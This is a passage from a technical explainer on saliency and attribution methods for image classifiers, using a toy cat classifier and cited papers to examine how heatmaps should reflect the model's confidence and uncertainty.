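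For the toy classifier, this probability gradient is (0.298, 0.149) for image A and (0.0049, 0.0025) for image B. Brightening patch 1 by 0.01 would raise confidence by about 0.3 percentage points for A but only 0.005 points for B.

### Dividing up the score

A decomposition gives the pixels numbers that add up to the output. The simplest comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a straight line near a reference point. If $\tilde{x}$ is a reference picture for which the output is zero, then

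$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Each term in the sum is one pixel's share. The higher-order terms belong to no single pixel, so the explanation is usually incomplete.

They vanish for one important kind of network. Many classifiers consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the units have no biases (constants added to the sum), doubling the brightness of the picture doubles every class score. The reference can then be an almost black version of the same picture, and each share becomes the gradient times the input:

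$$R_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A pixel gets a large share only if it is bright and the network responds to it. In the toy classifier, the shares are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for image A, and 4 and 2 for image B. The shares add up to the cat score, which is 1.5 for image A and 6 for image B. These scores are also the margins because the rival's score is 0.

The formula fails for the probability, which isn't a linear function of brightness. It gives image B shares of about 0.010 and 0.005, which add up to 0.015, although B's confidence is 0.9975.

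Sensitivity and decomposition can even rank pixels in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments that return 1.05 and 10 times the money put in. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second because its rate is higher. But if the investor has put $100 into the first and $5 into the second, the first contributes $105 to the final capital and the second only $50. The same reversal occurs in a toy picture whose two patches have brightness 0.25 and 1. Its cat score is 1.5, as for image A, so its confidence is also 82%. The score is twice as sensitive to patch 1 as to patch 2, but patch 1 contributes only 0.5 to it, while patch 2 contributes 1.

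### One step of relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network to the pixels, also gives a decomposition. The amount a unit receives is its *relevance*. One common rule counts only positive weights:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+} R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of lower unit $j$, $R_k$ is the relevance of upper unit $k$, and $w_{jk}^+$ is the weight between them, or zero if that weight is negative.

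For example, suppose the lower units U and V have outputs of 1 and 2. Upper unit P gives them weights of 3 and 1, and upper unit Q gives them weights of 1 and 2. P already has a relevance of 10 and Q a relevance of 5. Montavon and colleagues break the calculation into four steps:

1. Add up the weighted inputs of each upper unit. P gets 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and Q gets 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.
2. Divide each upper unit's relevance by this sum, which gives 2 for P and 1 for Q.
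3. For each lower unit, multiply these results by its weights and add them. U gets 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and V gets 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.
4. Multiply by the lower unit's own output. U's relevance is 1 × 7 = 7, and V's is 2 × 4 = 8.

The lower units now have a total of 15, the same as P and Q had, as the conservation rule requires. If the rule holds at every layer, the pixel shares add up to the class score. Biases complicate this because part of a unit's output then comes from a constant and not from the layer below. Arras and colleagues split each bias equally among the unit's inputs, which preserves the total but gives some relevance to inputs that contributed nothing to the unit's output.

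The toy classifier has only one layer. Patch 1 contributes two thirds of image A's score and patch 2 contributes one third, so relevance propagation gives (1, 0.5), the same as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods also agree for deep ReLU networks if relevance propagation uses a rule that counts both positive and negative weights.

The choice of rule affects how a heatmap shows evidence against the class. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 5 and receives +6 from input U and −1 from input V. A rule that counts both signs assigns U and V relevances of 6 and −1, while the positive-only rule assigns 5 and 0. A third rule doubles the positive part and subtracts the negative part once, assigning 10 and −5. Under all three rules, the two values add up to the unit's relevance of 5.

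Montavon and colleagues recommend allowing negative relevance when a prediction is uncertain, because some pixels may then contradict it. That seems sensible, but it means the amount of negative relevance in a heatmap depends partly on a setting, so a large negative area doesn't measure the classifier's doubt.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, a decomposition that also works for probabilities. In their formula, $x'$ is the starting picture, or *baseline*, which is usually black:

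$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the pixel's average gradient on the path from the baseline to the real picture. Multiplying it by the pixel's change in brightness gives the pixel's share. The shares add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the two pictures, and this property is called *completeness*.

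Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when someone uses the output as a number, such as to set an insurance premium, not just to pick the top class. By the same reasoning, completeness matters more to a user who cares about the confidence than to one who cares only about the label.

In the toy classifier, the cat probability is 0.5 for the black picture and 0.818 for image A, a difference of 0.318. Both patches brighten together along the path and patch 1 always has twice the effect, so patch 1's share of the difference is 0.212 and patch 2's is 0.106. For image B, the difference is 0.4975 and the shares are 0.332 and 0.166. The shares can't exceed 1/3 and 1/6 however bright the picture gets, because the probability can't exceed 1 and the difference therefore can't exceed 0.5.

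This leaves 0.5 of each confidence unexplained. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, and they report that black pictures meet this condition for image networks. A neutral picture can't meet it here, because its probability is 0.5 when there are only two classes.

The choice of baseline can also change the pattern. Sarpong and Commey take the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it, because only that input changes. For the same reason, a black pixel always gets zero credit when the baseline is black, which is a problem if the picture shows a black cat.

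A different baseline can also be useful. With image A as the baseline for image B, the shares are 0.12 and 0.06. They add up to 0.18, the amount by which B's confidence exceeds A's, so they directly explain the difference.

### The heatmaps for images A and B

The table collects the results for the toy classifier:

| Explanation | Image A (81.8%) | Image B (99.75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
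| Gradient of the probability | (0.298, 0.149) | (0.0049, 0.0025) |
| Decomposition of the margin | (1, 0.5) | (4, 2) |
| Integrated gradients of the probability | (0.212, 0.106) | (0.332, 0.166) |

As confidence rises from A to B, the probability gradient shrinks, the margin decomposition becomes four times as large, integrated gradients grow by just over half, and the score gradient stays the same. All four results are correct. B has four times as much evidence for "cat" as A, and its probability is also much harder to change.

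Rescaling each heatmap to its strongest pixel hides these differences, because all eight become (1, 0.5). Squared gradients would become (1, 0.25) for both images. The rescaled heatmaps show which patch matters more, but not how confident the classifier is or which method produced them.

Rescaling harms decompositions most. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. After rescaling, the attributions no longer add up to the output. Rescaling still has a practical use, since a probability gradient for image B would look blank on a scale that suits image A. A simple remedy is to print the original total beside each rescaled heatmap, here 1.5 for A and 6 for B.

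### A score is not a choice

A decomposition of the cat score explains why that score is high, but a classifier outputs "cat" only because the other scores are lower. This distinction doesn't matter in the toy classifier, because the other class's score is always 0.

It does make a difference in the three-class example from the previous section, where the scores are $2x_1 + x_2$ for cat, $2x_1$ for dog and $x_2$ for car. For the picture with the dog as main rival, the cat score is about 2.5, with 1.8 from patch 1 and 0.7 from patch 2. A heatmap of the cat score therefore gives patch 1 more than 70% of the relevance. But patch 1 also adds 1.8 to the dog score, so the cat's lead of 0.7 over the dog comes entirely from patch 2.

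Someone who wants to know why the answer was "cat" and not "dog" therefore needs a decomposition of the margin, or some other contrast between classes. With gradient times input or integrated gradients, the heatmap of a difference between two scores is the difference between their heatmaps, so subtracting the dog heatmap from the cat heatmap decomposes the margin, provided the software hasn't rescaled them first.

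### The case for gradients

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) argues that decompositions are the wrong kind of explanation for many classifiers. For classifiers whose probabilities are differentiable, meaning that they change smoothly with the input, the paper tries to derive the right attribution from a definition of faithfulness.

Part of their definition concerns signs. If a feature's attribution is positive, raising the feature slightly should raise the probability, and lowering it slightly should lower the probability. They prove that the gradient always meets this condition, and that no attribution that meets it can give a feature the opposite sign from the gradient's.

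The word "slightly" is necessary. Potyka and colleagues give the example of an anomaly detector that becomes more confident as a measurement moves away from 0 in either direction. At −0.5 its probability is 0.56. Raising the measurement to 0 lowers the probability to 0.50, but raising it to 1 increases the probability to 0.73, so no single sign describes the effect of every increase. They prove that the gradient's signs are right for changes of any size if the probability only rises or only falls as each feature increases.

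The rest of the definition concerns amounts. The numbers $s_i$ should predict what happens to the probability $C$ after a small change $h$ to the input:

$$C(x + h) = C(x) + \sum_i h_i s_i + e(h), \qquad \frac{e(h)}{\|h\|} \to 0 \text{ as } h \to 0$$

The error $e(h)$ must shrink faster than the change itself. Potyka and colleagues prove that only the gradient meets this condition. If another attribution predicts a different effect in some direction, the gradient's error in that direction becomes negligible relative to the other attribution's error as the change gets smaller.

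The proof is sound, but the condition is nearly the textbook definition of a gradient, so the result depends on whether faithfulness should mean predicting small changes. Potyka and colleagues themselves say that what the scores should represent is a philosophical question.

They also ran experiments on three collections of tabular data, using logistic regression, a classifier that applies the softmax to a weighted sum of the features. They measured how well each method's ranking of the features matched the ranking by weight, where 1 means the same order:

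| Data | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Breast tumours | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |

SILO and LIME each fit a simple linear formula near the input, so both estimate something close to a gradient. Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP doesn't seem to capture the classifier's behaviour at all. With small neural networks instead of logistic regression, SHAP's correlation with the gradient was again low, at 0.26 to 0.30, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for LIME.

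This comparison is unfair to SHAP. The gradient was certain to get a perfect result, because the gradient of a logistic regression is its weights times a constant. SHAP divides up the difference between the output and a reference output, so its values depend on the feature values as well as the weights. For one patient in the diabetes data, SHAP gave body mass index a slightly negative value (−0.006), although its weight is strongly positive (2.855). That would be correct if the patient's index was slightly below the reference. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing attributions of these two types separately for this reason.

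Other tests favour decompositions. Arras and colleagues trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, then deleted words from 4,963 posts in the order each explanation ranked them. When they deleted the most relevant words from correctly classified posts, accuracy fell fastest with relevance propagation, more slowly with squared gradients and slowest with random deletion. Squared gradients did worse than relevance propagation partly because they cannot be negative. When the topic being explained was not motorcycles, relevance propagation gave the word "ride" a strongly negative score, while the squared gradient gave it a positive one.

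But deleting a word is a large change, so this test favors decompositions, just as the comparison with weights favors gradients. The table shows how well each method predicts the toy classifier's behavior, comparing the actual fall in confidence with the falls predicted from the probability gradient and from integrated gradients. The predictions from integrated gradients assume that each patch's share is spread evenly over its brightness.

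| Change | Actual fall | Predicted from gradient | Predicted from integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dim patch 1 by 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0042 |
| B: dim patch 1 by 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0017 |
| A: blacken patch 1 | 0.195 | 0.149 | 0.212 |
| B: blacken patch 1 | 0.117 | 0.010 | 0.332 |
| A: blacken both patches | 0.318 | 0.224 | 0.318 |
| B: blacken both patches | 0.498 | 0.015 | 0.498 |

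Mathematically, the gradient must be accurate for tiny changes, and integrated gradients must be accurate for the total effect of removing everything. For removing a single patch, both are roughly right at 82% confidence and badly wrong at 99.75%. In image B, patch 2 alone is enough for 88% confidence, so removing patch 1 lowers confidence much less than its share suggests. The more confident the classifier is, the more it matters which kind of change the user has in mind.

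With real networks, completeness doesn't guarantee that the marked pixels form a recognisable object either. Samek and colleagues deleted pixels from a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog in the order given by integrated gradients. Deleting 10% of the pixels removed most of the network's score, although the dog still looked almost intact. They explain that the method focuses on the pixels to which the network is most sensitive.

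### Why one heatmap can't do both

For piecewise-linear models, which include ordinary ReLU networks, a heatmap cannot in general both show how the network reacts to changes in its input and account for its output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove this in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*.

Such a network divides all possible pictures into regions. Within each region, the class score is a simple linear formula, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight per pixel and one constant. Srinivas and Fleuret consider two properties of a heatmap:

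- *Weak dependence*: within a region, the heatmap is the same for every picture and depends only on $w$ and $b$. Gradients have this property.
- *Completeness*: someone who has the heatmap and the picture can work out the score. This is looser than the completeness of integrated gradients, since the numbers don't have to add up to the score directly.

The proof is a matter of counting. With $D$ pixels, the formula for a region contains $D + 1$ numbers, but a heatmap contains only $D$. If the heatmap depends only on the formula, then two different formulas must share the same heatmap. They give different scores for some picture in the region, and nobody could tell from the heatmap which score is right. (Strictly, the heatmap must also vary continuously with the formula. Otherwise one could hide two numbers in the digits of one.)

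For example, two formulas for the cat score, $2x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2 + 1$, have the same gradient, (2, 1). For image A they equal 1.5 and 2.5, and the gradient can't show which is correct.

The conflict disappears if the network has no biases, because $b$ is then always zero and the gradient is enough to recover the score, as in the toy classifier. It also disappears if the heatmap only has to explain the difference from a baseline in the same region. Srinivas and Fleuret regard both as special cases, since practical networks have many biases and many regions.

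They illustrate the cost of completeness with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. Integrated gradients from a black baseline give these results:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

All three inputs lie in the same region, where the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. But integrated gradients also include the part of the path where $x_2$ mattered more, and this part makes up a smaller share of the path as the input gets brighter. Their function is zero everywhere else, so it has jumps that a ReLU network can't reproduce. The jumps aren't essential, since the continuous function $x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\max(0, x_1 - 1) - 2\max(0, x_2 - 1)$ gives the same table.

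If this output were the margin over a rival class, the classifier would make the same decision on all three inputs, with rising confidence. Rescaling removed every effect of confidence on the heatmap in images A and B, but it would not do so here, because the order of the two inputs reverses.

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to keep more than $D$ numbers. For a ReLU network with biases $b$, they prove that

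$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The first sum is gradient times input, and the second adds up a share for each bias in the network. The input gradient and the bias shares form the *full gradient*. It is complete, because the two sums add up to the score, and it stays constant within each region. In the version of the example without jumps, the full gradient for all three inputs consists of the input gradient (3, 1) and bias shares of −2 and 2. At (2, 2), the inputs contribute 6 and 2, the bias shares cancel, and the total is 8.

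The bias shares help explain confidence. Adding a constant of 4.5 to the toy classifier's cat score would give image A a margin of 6 and a confidence of 99.75%, the same as image B. Its score gradient would still be (2, 1) and its pixel shares (1, 0.5). Three quarters of the margin would come from a constant that does not depend on the image, and only the full gradient would show this.

The full gradient is harder to show to a user, since it contains a number for every bias as well as every pixel. For convolutional networks, whose layers keep the layout of the picture, Srinivas and Fleuret combine these numbers into a single heatmap called FullGrad. They make one map from the input part and one from each feature's bias shares, drop the signs, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the picture, and add the maps together.

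FullGrad did well in their tests on ImageNet, where blackening the pixels it marked as least important changed the network's output less than blackening those chosen by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or two other methods. It did poorly at finding which pixels to remove to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, a task that requires signed importance values. Because FullGrad is again a single heatmap, it can't be both complete and weakly dependent. Its rescaling step also discards the totals, so the heatmap no longer adds up to the score.

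## Should the explanation change when only the confidence changes?

Take again two photographs that a classifier labels "cat", one with 82% confidence and the other with 99.8%. There are four main answers to whether their explanations should differ:

- No, because an explanation concerns the decision, and the decision is the same.
- The marks should become stronger or weaker but stay in the same places.
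- Yes, because an explanation has to account for the confidence as well as the class.
- The decision and the doubt should have separate explanations.

### Explaining only the decision

Someone who acts only on the label has little use for an explanation that varies with confidence. If a program sorts photographs into folders by label, two photographs labeled "cat" go into the same folder even if the model is more confident about one of them, so the explanation for putting them there needn't mention confidence.

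The sufficient sets of Kelly and Chockler make this idea precise. Their definitions treat each pixel as a switch, either visible or masked. The output is also a switch, which is on if the classifier still returns the original class. Confidence plays no part. They define three sets of pixels, each with no unnecessary members:

- A *sufficient* set gets the original class on its own, with everything else masked.
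- A *necessary* set is one whose removal changes the class, even with everything else visible.
- A *complete* set is both sufficient and necessary.

In the toy classifier, the cat score is $2x_1 + x_2$ and masking turns a patch black. Either patch of image A is sufficient, because each alone gives a positive cat score. The classifier stops choosing cat only when both patches are masked, which leaves a tie, so the complete set contains both. The same is true of image B. By these definitions, the two images have identical explanations, even though the classifier is 82% confident in one and 99.75% confident in the other.

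However, a sufficient set may only just preserve the decision. The network's confidence in "washbasin" was only 4% for the sufficient set from the photograph described earlier. That set may explain why the network answered "washbasin", but not why it was 60% confident in that answer for the whole picture.

Such a decision can also change easily. In another of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a ResNet50 network classifies a photograph as "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and a small set of pixels is sufficient for that class. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (they give the number as both 10 and 20) changes the class to "adolescent newt". When the whole photograph is visible, the class is "ladybug" again.

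Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter kind of sufficient set that remedies this fragility without using confidence. Such a set must keep the class whichever of the other pixels are visible, and the ladybug set fails this condition. The stricter definition still treats a near tie and a near certainty alike, so it's of little help to someone who wants to know how close the decision was.

### Keeping the heatmap on a blurred fish

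Another reason to want a fixed explanation is that blurring a photograph of a fish leaves the fish in the same place, so most people would expect the heatmap to stay on it.

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, found that it often doesn't. They blurred a photograph of a man and a fish and compared each Grad-CAM heatmap for "fish" with the one for the clear picture. A correlation of 1 means the same pattern:

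| Blur level | Confidence in "fish" | Correlation with clear heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.988 | 0.814 |
| 16 | 0.390 | −0.314 |
| 24 | 0.044 | −0.199 |
| 32 | 0.053 | 0.420 |

The network's top class was "dog" at the two highest levels of blur. At level 16 it was still "fish", although the confidence had fallen and the marks had moved from the fish to the man and the background.

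Their method, Debiased-CAM, trains a network to put the marks back:

1. Train an ordinary network on clear pictures and save its heatmap for the true class of each picture.
2. Make blurred copies of the pictures.
3. Train a new network on the blurred copies to predict the right class and also to produce a heatmap close to the saved one.

The training loss is

$$L = L_y(y, \hat{y}) + \omega\, L_M(M_{\text{clear}}, M_{\text{blurred}})$$

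The term $L_y$ penalises wrong class predictions, $L_M$ is the mean squared difference between the two heatmaps, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the heatmap term. Another version also estimates the blur level, so one network can handle many levels.

On photographs from wearable cameras, ordinary retraining on blurred pictures raised the correlation between the blurred and clear pictures' heatmaps by less than 44%, while Debiased-CAM raised it by up to 229%. In one example at blur level 32, confidence was 0.027 with the ordinary network and 0.992 with the debiased one, and the correlation was 0.11 and 0.96 respectively. For the fish at level 16, debiasing raised the confidence from 0.39 to 0.89, but the correlation only from −0.31 to −0.10.

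The restored heatmap doesn't explain the ordinary network's prediction on the blurred picture. Zhang and colleagues accept that the shifted heatmaps of their baseline networks "truly reflect the model reasoning". If the ordinary network classified the blurred picture based on the man, a heatmap highlighting the fish would hide that.

The restored heatmap could be a good explanation of the new network. It is a real Grad-CAM map, computed from that network on the blurred picture. The new network was also more accurate on blurred pictures, which suggests that it learned to use what remained visible of the object. However, the training rewards a map for matching the clear picture's heatmap, whether or not the network relies on the marked pixels. Zhang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean this same match, so their measure doesn't show whether it does. A better test would be to delete the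 marked pixels from the blurred picture and check whether the new network's confidence falls. Zhang and colleagues also warn of a "dark pattern" in which developers retrain an unfair model's explanations to look fair.

Debiased-CAM therefore supports fixed explanations less than it first appears to. In its best examples, the confidence recovers along with the heatmap, so they don't show that one explanation fits both a confident and an uncertain prediction.

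Heatmaps also tend to change when a network becomes less certain. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested this on photographs of healthy and blighted leaves. It ran the network many times with random parts switched off (*dropout*) and used the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. As noise in the pictures increased, uncertainty rose and the heatmaps became less stable with both explanation methods tested. Where uncertainty was low, the heatmaps highlighted leaf veins or diseased spots. But noise changes the pixels as well as the uncertainty, so this doesn't prove that uncertainty itself changes the heatmaps. A changed heatmap may also be correct, if the network now relies on something else.

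### Scaling the marks by confidence

A compromise is to leave the marks where they are and make them fainter when the classifier is less sure. Decomposing the toy classifier's margin does this automatically. The shares are (1, 0.5) for image A and (4, 2) for image B, the same pattern at four times the strength.

With other methods, one has to add the scaling deliberately, for example by rescaling each heatmap to a maximum of 1 and multiplying it by the confidence. This would give about (0.82, 0.41) for A and (1.00, 0.50) for B. Few people would notice the difference in colour, although the odds in favour of "cat" are about 90 times as high for B as for A.

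The order of these two steps matters because rescaling afterwards would remove the difference again. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) includes heatmaps for two mineral grains that a network classified correctly, with probabilities of 0.967 and 0.806. Each map was rescaled separately, and according to the caption, readers should not compare their intensities.

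Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, build confidence into the heatmap itself. They study detectors that classify videos of faces as real or fake. They run each detector several times with slightly different random weights, and compute the weight of each late-layer feature $k$ as

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{runs}} p \cdot \text{mean}\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial A^k}\right)$$

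Here $p$ is the confidence in a given run, $n$ is the number of runs, and $A^k$ is a map of where feature $k$ appears in the picture. As in Grad-CAM, the heatmap is the weighted sum of these maps, with negative values set to zero.

This formula can make more confident predictions look weaker. The gradient of a probability contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so with two classes and the same score gradients, the weights are proportional to $p^2(1-p)$, which peaks at a confidence of two thirds and then falls towards zero. For the toy classifier's patches, the formula would make the weights about 50 times as large for image A as for image B. B's patches are four times as bright, so A's map would still be about 12 times as strong. With several runs, the pattern can change too, because runs with different confidence get different weights.

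Scaling an explanation by the model's confidence also carries over any errors in that confidence. Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation* that an overconfident network produces overconfident heatmaps. Calibration can help.

A more basic objection is that faintness can't show where the doubt comes from. In the earlier three-class example, two pictures both got "cat" at 60%, but the main rival was a dog in one and a car in the other. A different patch separated the cat from its main rival in each picture. But the cat score has the same gradient for both, so their heatmaps would be identical after scaling by confidence, and users would learn no more from the fainter marks than from the printed "60%".

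The regions an explanation should highlight may also change as confidence rises. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, the ranking of the two inputs reversed as the score grew.

### Accounting for the confidence itself

If someone uses the model's confidence, for instance to decide which patients a doctor should see first, an explanation of the class alone is not enough. Kelly and Chockler therefore add a condition on confidence. If the model classifies the whole image with confidence $c$, it must give a *δ-confident* sufficient set the same class with confidence at least $\delta c$.

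This makes the explanation depend on confidence, even in the toy classifier. With δ = 0.9, the explanation for image A must reach a confidence of 0.736. Patch 1 alone gives only 0.731, so the explanation must contain both patches. For image B the threshold is 0.898, and patch 1 alone gives 0.982, so patch 1 is enough. The classifier is less confident about image A, yet A has the larger explanation, because softmax flattens out near 1 and removing a patch therefore lowers B's confidence much less than A's.

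For real pictures, Kelly and Chockler approximate complete sets as follows:

1. Record the picture's class and confidence, and multiply the confidence by δ to get the threshold.
2. Rank the pixels by *responsibility*, an estimate of how much each one contributes causally to the class.
3. Start with one fully masked copy of the picture and one fully visible copy.
4. Go down the ranking, revealing each pixel in the masked copy and masking it in the visible copy.
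5. Stop when the first copy has the original class with enough confidence and the second copy has lost that class.

The revealed pixels form the δ-complete explanation. For the washbasin, the network gave these pixels a confidence of 0.757, higher than the 0.6 it gave the whole picture. When these pixels were masked, it classified the rest as "toilet seat".

A set that matches the original confidence exactly is called *1-complete*. To find one, the algorithm adds *adjustment pixels* to the complete set until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. It starts with pixels of high responsibility if the confidence is too low, and with pixels of low or zero responsibility if the confidence is too high, as with the washbasin.

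Lowering the confidence in "washbasin" from 0.757 to 0.6 required adding so many pixels that the final set covered 82% of the picture. The network also classifies the adjustment pixels by themselves as "washbasin", even though adding them to the complete set lowers its confidence. Adjustment pixels can thus reveal parts of a picture that lower the confidence, which an explanation of the decision alone would miss.

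The washbasin is an extreme case, but the average share of pixels needed to match the confidence is also high. Across three networks and three collections of photographs, about 4% of the pixels were enough on average to produce the class, but about 53% were needed to match the confidence (with a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points). Rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM gave similar averages for matching the confidence, at 54% and 59%.

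The main objection to requiring that an explanation account for the confidence is that such an explanation can mark half the picture, which doesn't narrow things down much. Kelly and Chockler say that, for the classifier, a 1-complete set is essentially equivalent to the whole image. Lowering δ doesn't remove the problem, because with δ = 0.5 the complete sets became smaller but the sets of adjustment pixels grew.

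The set may be this large partly because of how the algorithm searches. When the confidence is too high, the algorithm adds the pixels that matter least, so it needs many of them. It doesn't look for the smallest set that would match, so 53% is not a minimum. The confidences on masked pictures may also be unreliable, since networks are often badly calibrated on them.

Removing most of a picture often makes a network more confident. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, train a small network for each picture to find a compact mask that preserves the class. In their examples the marked pixels alone got a much higher confidence than the whole picture:

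| Class | Whole picture | Marked pixels only |
|---|---|---|
| Entlebucher (a dog breed) | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Zucchini | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Granny Smith apple | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Jackfruit | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Window shade | 0.22 | 0.78 |

For the dog, the mask kept only about 5% of the pixels. Suhail and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of irrelevant background. Their training objective probably contributes too. One term penalises any difference between the probabilities for the masked and the whole picture, but another rewards a high probability for the original class. In the last four examples, the second term has three to sixteen times the weight of the first.

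Whatever the cause, these masks don't explain the original confidence. The mask for the window-shade photograph leaves out a bird in the foreground. That bird may well be why the network was only 22% sure.

Even an exact match of confidence can hide a change in the doubt. If the whole picture gives cat 0.6, dog 0.3 and car 0.1, and the marked pixels give cat 0.6, dog 0.1 and car 0.3, the marked set has the right confidence but the wrong rival. The term that Suhail and colleagues use to compare all the probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would detect this:

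$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero only if every class keeps its probability, and here it is about 0.22.

These difficulties come mostly from requiring each pixel to be either in or out. A decomposition gives most pixels a small share, so it can account for the confidence without marking half the picture equally. The integrated gradients from image A to image B divided the 18-point difference between them in this way. But a decomposition needs a reference picture, and a negative share doesn't show which rival class the pixel supports.

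### Explaining the decision and the doubt separately

The remaining option is to keep the explanation of the decision unchanged and add a separate explanation of the uncertainty. A user could then see the ears that suggest a cat on one map and the snout that might belong to a dog on another.

*Deliberative explanations* take this approach. Wang and Vasconcelos, in *Deliberative Explanations* (2019), describe a network's doubt as a list of "insecurities", each consisting of a region and the two classes that the region could belong to. They find them in four steps:

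1. Make a heatmap for each class, and another for a *difficulty score* that measures how hard the picture is to classify.
2. At each location, list the three classes with the strongest marks.
3. For every pair of classes that appears in such a list, multiply their two heatmaps and the difficulty heatmap together.
4. Keep the locations where the product exceeds a threshold.

The product is large only where both classes have strong support and the picture is hard to classify. In a photograph of a glaucous gull, the legs and belly were ambiguous between a California gull and a herring gull, which share that colouring. The bill and forehead were ambiguous between a western gull and a glaucous gull. The pair need not include the class the network chose.

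The simplest difficulty score is 1 minus the confidence. Another is the *entropy* of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Wang and Vasconcelos got better results from a separate network trained to predict difficulty. On photographs of scenes, the average overlap with the correct regions was 23.8% with the network's score, 21.8% with confidence and 20.7% with entropy. It was still 23.3% without the difficulty heatmap, so most of the information in that test came from the overlap of the class heatmaps.

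People also saw a region alongside example pictures of five classes, and were asked which two classes the region could belong to. They chose the algorithm's pair for 51.9% of the insecurities and 26.3% of random crops of the same size. They agreed with one another on 59.4% of the insecurities and 33.7% of the random crops.

These results show that the regions look ambiguous to people, but not that they caused the network's uncertainty. The automatic test also defined the correct regions by features the classes share, such as bill shape, rather than by the network's behaviour. Masking a region and checking whether the rival class's probability falls would test this more directly.

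Other methods attribute the uncertainty itself to pixels. Along with their confidence-scaled maps, Kose and colleagues make an uncertainty map from the gradient of the entropy:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_{ij}}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Each pixel's value is the rate at which the uncertainty would change if the pixel became brighter. With only two classes, this can't show new regions, because the entropy depends on a single probability and its gradient is that probability's gradient multiplied by one number. For image A in the toy classifier, the probability gradient is (0.298, 0.149) and the entropy gradient is (−0.447, −0.224), the same pattern with the sign reversed.

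Kose and colleagues found that their uncertainty maps highlighted the edges of faces, while their confidence-scaled heatmaps highlighted the centre. This difference probably comes from computing one map at the pixels and the other at a late layer. It can't come from using entropy instead of probability when the detector only separates real from fake.

With three classes, the entropy gradient adds information that the probability gradient lacks. In the picture where cat has 0.6, dog 0.3 and car 0.1, the gradient of the cat probability is (0.12, 0.18), so brightening patch 2 does most to raise confidence. The entropy gradient is about (−0.28, −0.09), so brightening patch 1 does most to reduce uncertainty across all three classes, mainly by ruling out the car. However, entropy is at its maximum when all classes are equally likely, so its gradient is zero for every patch and the map is blank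 just when the classifier is most uncertain.

Doubt can also have different causes. A picture may contain little evidence for any class, or strong evidence for several. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, separate these cases with a network that outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of $K$ classes. They then compute

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$$

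The *belief* $b_k$ is the support for class $k$, and the *vacuity* $u$ is the lack of evidence. The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. With two classes, each class has a probability of 50% whether the evidence is 0 and 0 or 30 and 30. The vacuity is 1 in the first case and only 0.03 in the second, where the uncertainty comes from conflicting evidence, or *dissonance*.

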